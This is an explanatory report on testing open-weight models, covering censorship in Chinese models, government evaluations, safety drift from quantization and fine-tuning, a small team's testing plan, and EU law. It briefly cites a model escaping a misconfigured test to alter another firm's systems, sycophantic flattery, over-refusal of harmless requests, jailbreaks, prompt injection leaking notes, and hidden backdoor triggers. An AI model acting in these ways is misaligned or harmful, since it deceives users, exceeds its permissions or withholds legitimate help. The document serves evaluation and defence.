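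In remarks quoted by SecurityBrief UK, CrowdStrike's researchers say they picked political words because those biases were easy to anticipate, and that other models may react to their own trigger words. American models might have some that nobody has thought to test.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". CrowdStrike's result is an example, because a standard coding test wouldn't mention Tibet. An integrator that builds an app for Tibetan exiles might well mention Tibet in the app's standing instructions, and should test the model with those instructions in place.

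### Perplexity retrains R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove the censorship by training R1 further to answer the questions it had avoided. It named the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence.

To test whether the retraining had worked, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and other AI models judged how likely R1 1776 was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer, according to Perplexity's *R1 1776*. The company also checked that the retraining hadn't damaged the model's mathematics and reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* compares the two models on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and MATH-500.

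Perplexity claims more than this test can show. It describes R1 1776 as providing "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", but a model can answer every question directly and still get the facts wrong. To support the claim, someone would have to check the answers against reliable sources and include subjects on which an American company might itself be biased. Perplexity also retrained the model, chose the questions and ran the test, so it could easily have trained for the test without meaning to.

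*Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of steering public opinion through the content it provides rather than simply blocking answers. A retrained model could stop refusing questions about Taiwan and still describe the island's history in Beijing's terms, so a drop in refusals isn't enough to show that the guidance is gone. The finding is about such developers in general and doesn't show that R1 1776 has this fault.

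CAISI's scores for R1 tell an integrator which problems to look for in R1 1776, but not whether Perplexity fixed them.

### Who decides what counts as honest?

A reader could reasonably suspect that the government wanted CAISI to find American models better than DeepSeek's. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to look for foreign influence in them. When CAISI released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates".

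CAISI put the same questions to American models, so the charge that it tests only foreign models isn't quite right. The problem is the choice of questions, because a test that counts only the Chinese government's false claims can give a perfect score to a model that repeats the American government's false claims.

Academic tests can have the same gap. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high 1,200 questions in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and checked the 7,200 answers for Chinese propaganda and hostility to the United States. Neither measure would detect unfair hostility to China.

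Tests on other subjects are less favorable to American models. *Hawkish AI?* (Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan) measures how aggressively models advise a country to respond in more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek was more hawkish than GPT-4o, but about as hawkish as Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares those two models. In April 2025, a version of GPT-4o flattered its users, a form of dishonesty that a test about Taiwan would not detect.

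CAISI's main finding still seems sound. Testers in Estonia and Sweden also found the Chinese government's views built into Chinese models, and CEIAS found them in answers about unrelated countries. These testers are all in Europe, and intelligence services have their own interests, but it's unlikely that they all invented the same fault. However, evidence that DeepSeek repeats Chinese propaganda doesn't show that American models are honest, a conclusion Lutnick's statement encourages.

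A fairer test would include falsehoods that different governments have promoted. Alongside questions about Tiananmen, it could include one about whether Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003, as the US government claimed. It would also separate questions of fact from political questions. The evidence shows that soldiers killed protesters in 1989, so an answer that denies it is wrong. Whether Taiwan should be independent is a political question, so testers can only require an answer to describe the main positions accurately.

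The testers should also publish enough questions and marked answers for critics to challenge individual decisions. With open-weight models, critics can run the same questions on the same model files.

### Open models and the US review

In 2026 the Trump administration began a voluntary safety review of powerful AI models that appears to leave out open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a review of certain closed models for cyber risk that "reportedly" hadn't covered open ones so far. On 13 August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme "apparently" excluded them, and called it secretive. It is unclear whether the exclusion still stands, so until the government says otherwise, an integrator shouldn't assume that anyone has reviewed an open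 model under this programme.

MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. Some officials had suggested restrictions on Chinese open models, and the campaign argued that open models were too valuable to restrict. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks they should still undergo a safety review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark, whose closed version 1.1 got out of a misconfigured test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why releasing them should exempt the model from the same tests.

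Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. That is true, but removing them is usually much easier with open weights. His case is stronger for ordinary apps, because most integrators don't want to remove a model's safeguards and a review would show them how well those safeguards work.

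He also wants the government to ban models that fail. He argues that it could enforce a ban through sites like Hugging Face and the cloud companies whose servers run the largest models. This might work for a model that needs a data centre, but it would do little about one that runs on a laptop and that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Extending the review wouldn't by itself produce honesty tests, because the programme is concerned with cyber risk.

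Private organizations have filled part of the gap. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. The model refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or on biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although it helped develop the framework by Tse and colleagues.

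CAISI's result for the same model looks different at first, because GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious hacking requests it was given. But it never refused in CAISI's ten other tasks, which involved building an attack step by step with no stated bad intent. GLM-5.2 seems to react more to how malicious a request sounds than to what the work could be used for. An integrator that saw only one of these results would get the wrong impression of how often the model refuses.

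American models have weaknesses here too. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of requests in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Can central tests spare integrators the work?

Government tests can spare small app teams some of the work of checking models. Few such teams could build a simulated office and attack an agent in it 31 ways, and CAISI's results are free. Government testers can also check developers' own claims, which matters when a model card contains no other information. DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), which had chosen its benchmarks in advance, found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

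The biggest limitation of these tests is that CAISI mostly covers the most powerful Chinese models, while a phone app might use one with 4 billion parameters. The R1 name can mislead integrators because DeepSeek also gave it to much smaller models, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. CAISI's results for the full R1 don't apply to them. Alibaba's popular Qwen models deserve more attention than they get. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

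CAISI now publishes its evaluations sooner after a model's release. Its DeepSeek evaluation came out about eight months after R1. The delay was 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking and 31 days for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June and NIST (2026) published results for on 17 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They found that its safeguards didn't block offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

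A small team can reasonably wait a month before it adopts a new model. But the results go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four weeks after CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so its results are closer to what an integrator would get than results from Z.ai's online service would be. It used a compressed copy, with 8 bits per parameter instead of the original 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check that the compression hadn't done serious damage, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on a science test and a mathematics test.

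Those two tests show that the 8-bit copy could still solve difficult problems, but not whether it refused as often as the original or resisted the same attacks. Many apps use 4-bit copies, which lose more detail, and a redistributor may have changed the chat template. CAISI also didn't test versions of the model with their safeguards removed.

Central testers can't examine every copy, because redistributors make new ones every day. But they could release a small public version of each test, with the questions and marking instructions, and keep a second set of questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass it. A redistributor could then run the public questions on its 4-bit copy and publish the score beside CAISI's score for the original. If the copy repeated noticeably more false claims, an integrator would know before downloading it.

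## A three-person team tests a model: what small integrators can do

Government testers can't examine every copy of a model, so an integrator has to test the copy it ships, together with the app's instructions.

In this invented example, three people make a note-taking app for laptops and want it to summarize notes and answer questions about them. They choose a 4-bit GGUF copy of Example-8B, a fictional open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The hours in this section are rough estimates for people who can program but have never tested a model.

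| Step | Staff hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the source and hash | 0.5 | None |
| 2. Pin the version | 0.5 | None |
| 3. Read the model card | 1 | None |
| 4. Put safety and honesty questions to the exact copy | 19 | About $1 |
| 5. Compare it with the original model | 8 | About $7 |
| 6. Limit what the model can touch | 4 | None |
| 7. Add a filter | 6 | None |
| 8. Give users a way to report answers | 5 | None |
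| 9. Retest after each change | 4 each time | About $1 |

The first eight steps take 44 hours, or about two working days per person, and less than $10 of computing.

The computing is cheap because the test has only 980 questions. If an answer averages 200 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) and the laptop produces 20 tokens a second, the run takes under three hours. The uncompressed original model needs about 16 GB for its weights alone, so the team rents a graphics processor for four hours. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham report paying about $1.50 an hour for one in *Lost in Refusal* (2026). A second AI model gives each answer a first score. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, could do this job, and *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports spending $2.72 on 2,160 calls to it.

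The first three steps are checks that proved worthwhile in earlier cases. The team downloads the model through the link on the developer's own website, records the file's hash, and has the app reject any other file. It also pins the version of the program that runs the model. Then it reads the model card for anything that would rule the model out, such as a known fault with long documents, because rejecting the model at this point would save the other 42 hours of work.

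### Compression can change refusals in either direction

The card's test results may not hold for the 4-bit copy. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its copy with 34.8%. But the copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it seems to have become warier of the wording rather than better at recognizing harm.

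Qwen2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The original produced harmful content for 18% of requests, and the 4-bit copy for 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any equally large change to the weights would have had the same effect. Compression changes each weight by a small rounding error. Kaya shuffled these errors, or replaced them with random noise of equal size, and added the result to the original weights. Over six such versions of each model, the average change in behaviour was close to zero. Reversing the real errors seemed to push behaviour the opposite way. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently.

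Ordinary quality checks can miss changes in how a model responds to jailbreaks. When Kaya added only half of the real rounding error to Llama, the model predicted text almost as well as before, but the rate at which it complied with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found more extreme cases among 51 combinations of model and compression method. In nine of them, answer quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, which many servers use.

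The results are better for Q4_K_M, the standard 4-bit GGUF recipe and the one the invented team would probably use. Kaya tried it on two models and saw no shift in either. In Kadadekar's study it changed refusals by at most 2.7 points, although one of the six Q4_K_M copies still failed the study's overall safety check. However, neither study covered an 8-billion-parameter model, and Kaya made the copies without a calibration file, which some publishers use.

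The evidence on honesty is more limited and harder to interpret. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. On HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct and an invented answer, 4-bit compression significantly raised the scores of three models and lowered those of three others. It did not significantly change any model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) found that compressed models were very likely to give false answers when the prompt was misleading, even though their internal activity still distinguished true from false. The team should therefore include some misleading prompts in its tests.

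### Harmless fine-tuning has side effects too

Suppose the team is also considering a version of Example-8B that somebody fine-tuned to summarize meetings. The training data contains nothing harmful, so the team might assume that the original model's safety results still apply.

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested that assumption on Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, then gave it harmful requests. An automatic safety checker flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning. The Korean figure rose just as much when they left out the Korean examples. They detected no change in English, so a team that tested only in English would have missed the problem.

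The real rise was probably smaller than the checker's estimate. Three native speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which version had written each answer, also found a rise, but one about 40 to 75% as large. The checker also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless questions, so part of the rise it measured came from a change in style.

In an experiment close to the invented app, they fine-tuned the same model to summarize news. Its summaries improved on a standard measure, but the rate of flagged Korean answers rose by 4.5 points. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports effects that differ between languages and models, so nobody can predict them from the training data alone. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues think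 most well-intentioned developers don't know they are shipping a less safe model.

Fine-tuning can also damage honesty while refusals stay the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which was published in Nature (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026). The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 points more often on average, and 11 points more often when the user had stated a false belief. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a refusal test would have missed the problem.

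Ibrahim and colleagues also got a weaker, less consistent version of this effect without training, by instructing two models to be warm. "Be friendly and encouraging" is an obvious thing for any integrator to write in an app's standing instructions, so the team has to test the model with the instructions it will ship.

### Choosing the questions and marking the answers

The team writes 300 of its 980 questions itself. Each of these comes with a different invented note, such as a recipe, a lecture or the minutes of a meeting, and asks for a summary or a fact. Some ask for facts that the note doesn't contain, to see whether the model replies that they are missing. In others, the user insists on something the note contradicts.

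The rest come from free public sets. XSTest has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The team uses all 450 and adds 230 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. The safe requests matter because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

Two free programs, Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness, can run the questions. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, sends them to a model, then records and scores the answers. It can test a model running in Ollama, but the team should run the model with the same software and chat template as its app. lm-evaluation-harness is useful for standard benchmarks such as TruthfulQA.

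A program can mark multiple-choice benchmarks instantly, but the result can depend on the method of marking. Abbas and colleagues scored one small model on the same 2,000 HaluEval questions in several ways. 4-bit compression appeared to improve the model's accuracy by 9.8 points when they compared the probabilities it gave to the two full answers, but to reduce it by 13.6 points when they had it choose a lettered option. The team should judge written answers, because that is what people who use the app will read.

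Searching those answers for phrases like "I can't" is also unreliable. A typical keyword detector found only a third of the refusals that Abbas and colleagues had marked by hand in a sample. One family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the detector's list had only straight ones. The sample deliberately included such cases, but even without them the detector found only 60% of refusals. WildGuard, a free model for classifying answers, found 95%.

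An AI judge still makes mistakes. Kaya's judge found harmful content in 21% of one model's answers, while a human reader found it in 38%. The gap came mostly from answers that the length limit had cut off. The team therefore reads all 300 answers about notes itself, which takes about five hours at a minute each, and leaves most of the public questions to the judge.

### What 300 clean answers prove

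Suppose the copy answers all 300 note questions without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For 300 questions, that is just under 1%.

The team can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one answer in 100 is seriously wrong, which still allows up to about 10,000 such answers per million.

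The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent and resemble what users will ask. Three hundred rewordings of one question would count as little more than one. The AdvBench requests don't resemble typical use, since few people ask a note-taking app for bomb instructions. They show how the model handles such requests but not how often users will get a harmful answer.

A perfect score is unlikely. If the team finds nine mistaken summaries in 300, its best estimate of the error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The right response may be to change the app, for example by showing the relevant lines of the note beside each summary so that users can catch mistakes themselves.

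### Comparing the copy with the original

The comparison shows whether compression caused a problem, but a small test can easily miss a real difference. For two separate sets of questions, the number needed for each version is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives about 430 questions per version, which is why the team uses 430 harmful requests. Even then it would miss one in five such rises.

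One test in Kaya's study was too small at first. A rebuilt copy of Qwen2.5 3B showed almost no change on the initial 150 prompts, but a rise of 4.8 points on all 562.

Giving both versions the same questions helps because the team can ignore every question on which the versions agree. Suppose the original complies with 22 of the 430 harmful requests and the copy with 43, including ten with which both comply. The original alone then complies with 12 and the copy alone with 33, which makes 45 disagreements. If compression made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. A split as uneven as 33 to 12 would happen by chance only about once in 400 tries, so the copy is very probably worse. If the versions disagree on about 10% of questions, this paired method needs about 310 questions instead of 430.

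A changed answer to one question is weak evidence. In Kaya's tests, even 8-bit copies got a different verdict from the original on 3 to 10% of prompts, but their overall rates hardly changed. The team should therefore compare totals, and set the temperature to zero for this comparison so that random word choice doesn't add noise. It should also decide beforehand which comparisons matter, because with three independent ones (harmful requests, safe requests and notes), the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

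People then read every pair of answers that the judge marked differently, plus 50 other pairs chosen at random, without knowing which version produced which answer. Kaya used a similar method. It focuses the reading on the doubtful cases and still spot-checks the judge's other verdicts.

If the copy is clearly worse, the team could switch to an 8-bit copy. Kaya recommends these where memory allows, because none of those tested changed significantly. An 8-bit copy of Example-8B would take up about 8.5 GB, which fits in a good laptop's memory. If that is too much, the team could try a 4-bit copy from another publisher and run the questions again.

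### Limits, filters and reports

Testing can't find every fault, so the team also limits the damage a bad answer can do. The model in the note-taking app can read the open note and propose text. It can't delete notes, send anything or reach the internet, and ordinary program code saves a change only after the user approves it. A model hijacked by an instruction hidden in a pasted web page therefore still can't send the notes to anyone.

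Silicon Sands News (2026), a newsletter for investors, calls such limits the cheapest and most reliable control available. The newsletter is not a scholarly source, but its reasoning is sound, because the limits work even against faults that nobody has discovered. The team would benefit from setting them before it writes any test questions, since a model that can't delete notes doesn't need to be tested on whether it deletes the wrong ones. Letting the model act would also make testing more expensive. *Risky-Bench* (2026) estimates that running one agent through about 1,000 multi-step tasks costs $50 to $500.

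The next layer is a filter, which the team has to add itself. François, Péran and colleagues warn in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) that safety tools often don't work together, which makes them slower and more expensive to build into an app. One recent option is Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. Plain-language rules would suit the team, which could write a rule for medical doses without filtering violent fiction.

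Small filters can be quite inaccurate. Abbas and colleagues compared a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard with human verdicts on 90 answers. It caught 57% of the harmful answers, and about half of those it flagged were harmless. WildGuard, which is seven times as large, caught about 80% of the harmful answers, and nearly 80% of those it flagged were in fact harmful.

When bad answers are rare, a filter that sounds accurate can still annoy people by blocking more good answers than bad ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, a filter that catches 80 of them but also blocks 2% of the good ones would block 198 good answers. The team can run its 250 safe requests and 300 notes through the filter to see how often it blocks good answers. A warning above a doubtful answer may be better than a block, especially in an app where people keep notes about illness, crime or grief.

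Users will find faults that the test missed. Each report should include the answer the user selects, the app's version and the model's hash. If the team confirms a fault, it adds a similar question, with an invented note, to its test set. If the team ever makes a phone version, the saved questions and answers will also provide the records that Google Play recommends.

The team retests whenever it changes the model file, the chat template, the standing instructions or the program that runs the model. Adding a language also calls for a retest, as the Korean results show. Retesting takes about four hours, because the questions already exist and a person only has to read the surprising answers.

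### What three people cannot test

A hidden trigger is a word or phrase that makes a sabotaged model misbehave. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, then 1,000 random questions will miss it 99% of the time. For a 95% chance of hitting it once, the team would need about 300,000 questions, which would take its laptop nearly five weeks. An attacker could also choose a phrase that nobody would type by accident, which would make random questions useless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) lists such triggers among the known direct routes to unsafe behaviour. The team's best protection is to get the model from a developer it trusts and to limit what the model can do.

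The team also cannot judge whether a model gives real help with weapons or hacking. A refusal test shows only whether the model gives an answer. It takes a biologist and a secure laboratory to determine whether its instructions for growing a dangerous virus would work. SaferAI and government institutes employ specialists for such work, and the team can look up their results for the original model. The risk is also lower for a small model, which usually contains less knowledge than the large models those institutes test.

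Auditing the training data is out of reach too, since three people couldn't read it all even if the developer published it.

Some honesty questions need experts too. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) tested how models respond in mental-health conversations, and its largest cost was 218 hours of human evaluation. Three programmers can spot a wrong date in a summary, but they may not recognize bad advice to someone with an eating disorder. They could have the app decline to give advice about eating disorders and show a helpline instead.

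### Sharing results by file hash

It seems wasteful for every small team to do this separately. If 1,000 teams each spent 27 hours on steps four and five, that would total about 13 years of full-time work, much of it on the same few popular files.

Teams that ship the same file could share part of the testing by using one set of results for the 680 public questions, provided the results identify the file by its hash. An integrator would look up the hash of its download and see how often that exact copy complied with harmful requests. At the invented team's $8 per model, the computing for the 200 most popular GGUF copies would cost only about $1,600, although larger models would cost more and people would still have to check the scoring.

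A public database for such results already exists. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for test results and a collection covering 22,235 models. Free converters turn Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness records into this format, so the invented team could contribute in a few minutes. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the tests in the collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

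The database isn't yet much help with compressed copies, because each record names the model and its developer but not the exact file. About 98% of the results also don't say which service ran the model. Such details can change scores a lot. Two groups reported 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model on the same general-knowledge test because they used different testing programs. The format has room for extra details, so contributors could add the file's hash now, along with the chat template, standing instructions and temperature. A required field for the hash would be better, at least for downloadable models, because people tend to skip optional ones.

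If testers shared results, a dishonest publisher could post excellent scores for a sabotaged copy, and the hash would only identify the file that the scores supposedly describe. So integrators should look for matching results from several unconnected testers, much as independent rebuilders could confirm a compression by repeating it. Developers could also train their models on the public questions, so the invented team's 300 notes are useful partly because nobody else has seen them.

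The team also has to do the work on those notes itself. Another team's results can show that a copy refuses as often as its original, but not whether the copy summarizes lecture notes correctly under this app's instructions. Sharing results would still save most of the eight hours the team spends on the comparison, and it would most help developers who would otherwise test nothing.

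## EU product rules and California's hosting rule: whom the law holds responsible

If the three-person team skips its tests and sells the note-taking app anyway, whether it faces legal consequences depends on where it sells the app and what goes wrong. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI models and products that use them. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices, and the Product Liability Directive determines who compensates people for harm from defective products.

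Suppose the team charges €20 for the app and bundles a 4-bit copy of Example-8B. A large company trained the model and released it free under the Apache 2.0 licence, and a volunteer compressed it.

### The model and the app have separate providers

The AI Act puts most of its duties on "providers" and treats the model and the app separately. The provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name, including by offering it for download. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, an amount typical of a model with a billion parameters.

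Example-8B would easily qualify. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training 8 billion parameters on, say, 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The large company is the model's provider, and the team doesn't take over that role by bundling the model. But under the Commission's guidelines, an integrator that sells an app containing a model in the EU counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly ruled out the model's use there.

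Under the act, the app is an AI system and the team is its provider. For an ordinary note-taking app, this involves little work. The team must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It must also mark generated text so that software can recognize it, except when the AI is helping with standard editing. Apps already on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Neither duty requires the app's summaries to be accurate.

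### Free models come with less paperwork

Developers of general-purpose models must normally give integrators documentation about the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements, and the data used for training and testing. The Commission says the documentation is meant to help integrators understand what a model can and can't do.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from this duty, from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. To qualify, it must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and it can't charge for the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that a developer can lose the exemption if it charges even just commercial users, or if it collects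 personal data from people who want access, unless it needs the data strictly for security.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times the figure for Example-8B. Developers of such models must test them for serious dangers and report incidents, even if the weights are free.

Every developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The team could use the summary to check whether Example-8B was trained on medical texts, but not how often its answers include a made-up dose.

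The exemption makes some sense because anyone can test an open-weight model, but the integrators who most need the documentation are often the least able to replace it with their own tests. Chae and colleagues' study of 500 model cards suggests developers won't reliably volunteer the information. A short list of known failures would take a large company very little work, and the law could require it even for free models.

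The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### The one-third rule misses the riskiest changes

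Under the Commission's guideline, people who modify a model can become model providers too, but only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The guideline isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the act differently.

Fine-tuning Example-8B on 40,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take the team about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold, a third of the original training, is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, or 125,000 times as much. Reaching it would cost roughly $300,000 at $2 an hour for a graphics processor.

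Integrators often don't know how much compute a developer used. In that case, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The team's compute would still be about 1/17,000 of the lower threshold.

Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), because the most dangerous modifications need very little computing power. Someone who removes the refusals from Example-8B therefore doesn't become a model provider, and neither does the volunteer who compresses it.

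The Commission only requires people whose modifications exceed the threshold to document their changes and any new training data. For a small modification, that would take a few lines. A much lower threshold would cover thousands of hobbyists who make harmless changes, but since they would have so little to write, there seems to be little reason to limit the requirement to people who spend hundreds of thousands of dollars.

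### What changed in the AI Act in 2026

The AI Act is much stricter about "high-risk" uses, such as some in education, employment and credit. If the team added a feature that marks pupils' exams, it would need to manage risks continuously, keep technical documentation and allow human oversight. It would also need to achieve the accuracy it declares, whereas the act sets no accuracy standard for the app without such a feature.

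In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

The same regulation requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

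This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for free models. The company behind Example-8B doesn't have to document the model for ordinary integrators, but it would apparently need a written agreement with a three-person team whose exam-marking app it doesn't know about. People download models from Hugging Face without negotiating an agreement. A standard document published alongside the model might be enough, but the regulation doesn't mention that option. Without one, a small team has little power to make a large company sign an agreement.

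The amendments also cover a customer who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If an education company adapted the note-taking app to grade students, that company would become the provider, and the app's team would have to give it technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The team can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its app into a high-risk system.

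A new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people without their consent. Providers break the law if they sell a system for this purpose, or if their system lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes. A developer who bundled an image model without testing it could therefore break the law without intending harm.

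The act has no similar rule for false answers. Such a rule would be harder to write, because every language model makes mistakes and lawmakers would have to decide how many to allow.

### The Cyber Resilience Act makes the team answer for security

The Cyber Resilience Act covers apps that people download and install, but generally not those they use only in a browser, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The app must also be able to connect to a device or network. The note-taking app probably meets this condition even if it runs the model offline, because it still fetches updates.

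Under the guidance on the act that the Commission adopted in July 2026, a company that assembles components into a product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if others made the parts. The team is therefore responsible for the security of an app that contains someone else's model and a volunteer's compressed file.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the finished app must meet the act's requirements, and that the team must exercise due diligence over the components it includes. The team doesn't have to show that each free component meets the requirements on its own. The act's preamble suggests checking a component's history of security updates, looking it up in databases of known flaws, or running extra security tests. For a model, the team could scan the file, compare its chat template with the original, and restrict what the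 model can access.

The act defines software as computer code. That includes the chat template, but it is less clear whether it includes the model's weights, which are numbers. The answer hardly affects the team, which has to secure the whole app either way. It could matter more to someone who distributes only weights.

Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026. Suppose attackers hide instructions in web pages, and when a user pastes the text into the app, the instructions make it leak the user's notes. Once the app's team learns of the attack, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national computer security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

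If attackers have exploited the same flaw only in other apps, the team doesn't have to report it to the authorities. It must still deal with the flaw and tell whoever maintains the component, unless the maintainer already knows. Under the guidance, the duty to tell the maintainer no longer applies if the component doesn't have one anymore. That could easily happen with a compressed model whose uploader has deleted their account, and the team would then have to handle the flaw alone.

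The team must normally handle security flaws for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the app if that is shorter. If an update during that time introduces security risks the team hadn't foreseen, such as by giving the model internet access, the law may treat the result as a new product that needs a fresh assessment.

The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) also lets the Commission set up voluntary schemes to assess the security of free software. If such a scheme covered popular compressed models, one assessment could help every integrator that uses the same file.

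All of these duties concern security. A summary that invents a meeting isn't a security flaw, however much trouble it causes.

### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. If the team substantially modifies an existing app after that date, the modified version counts as a new product.

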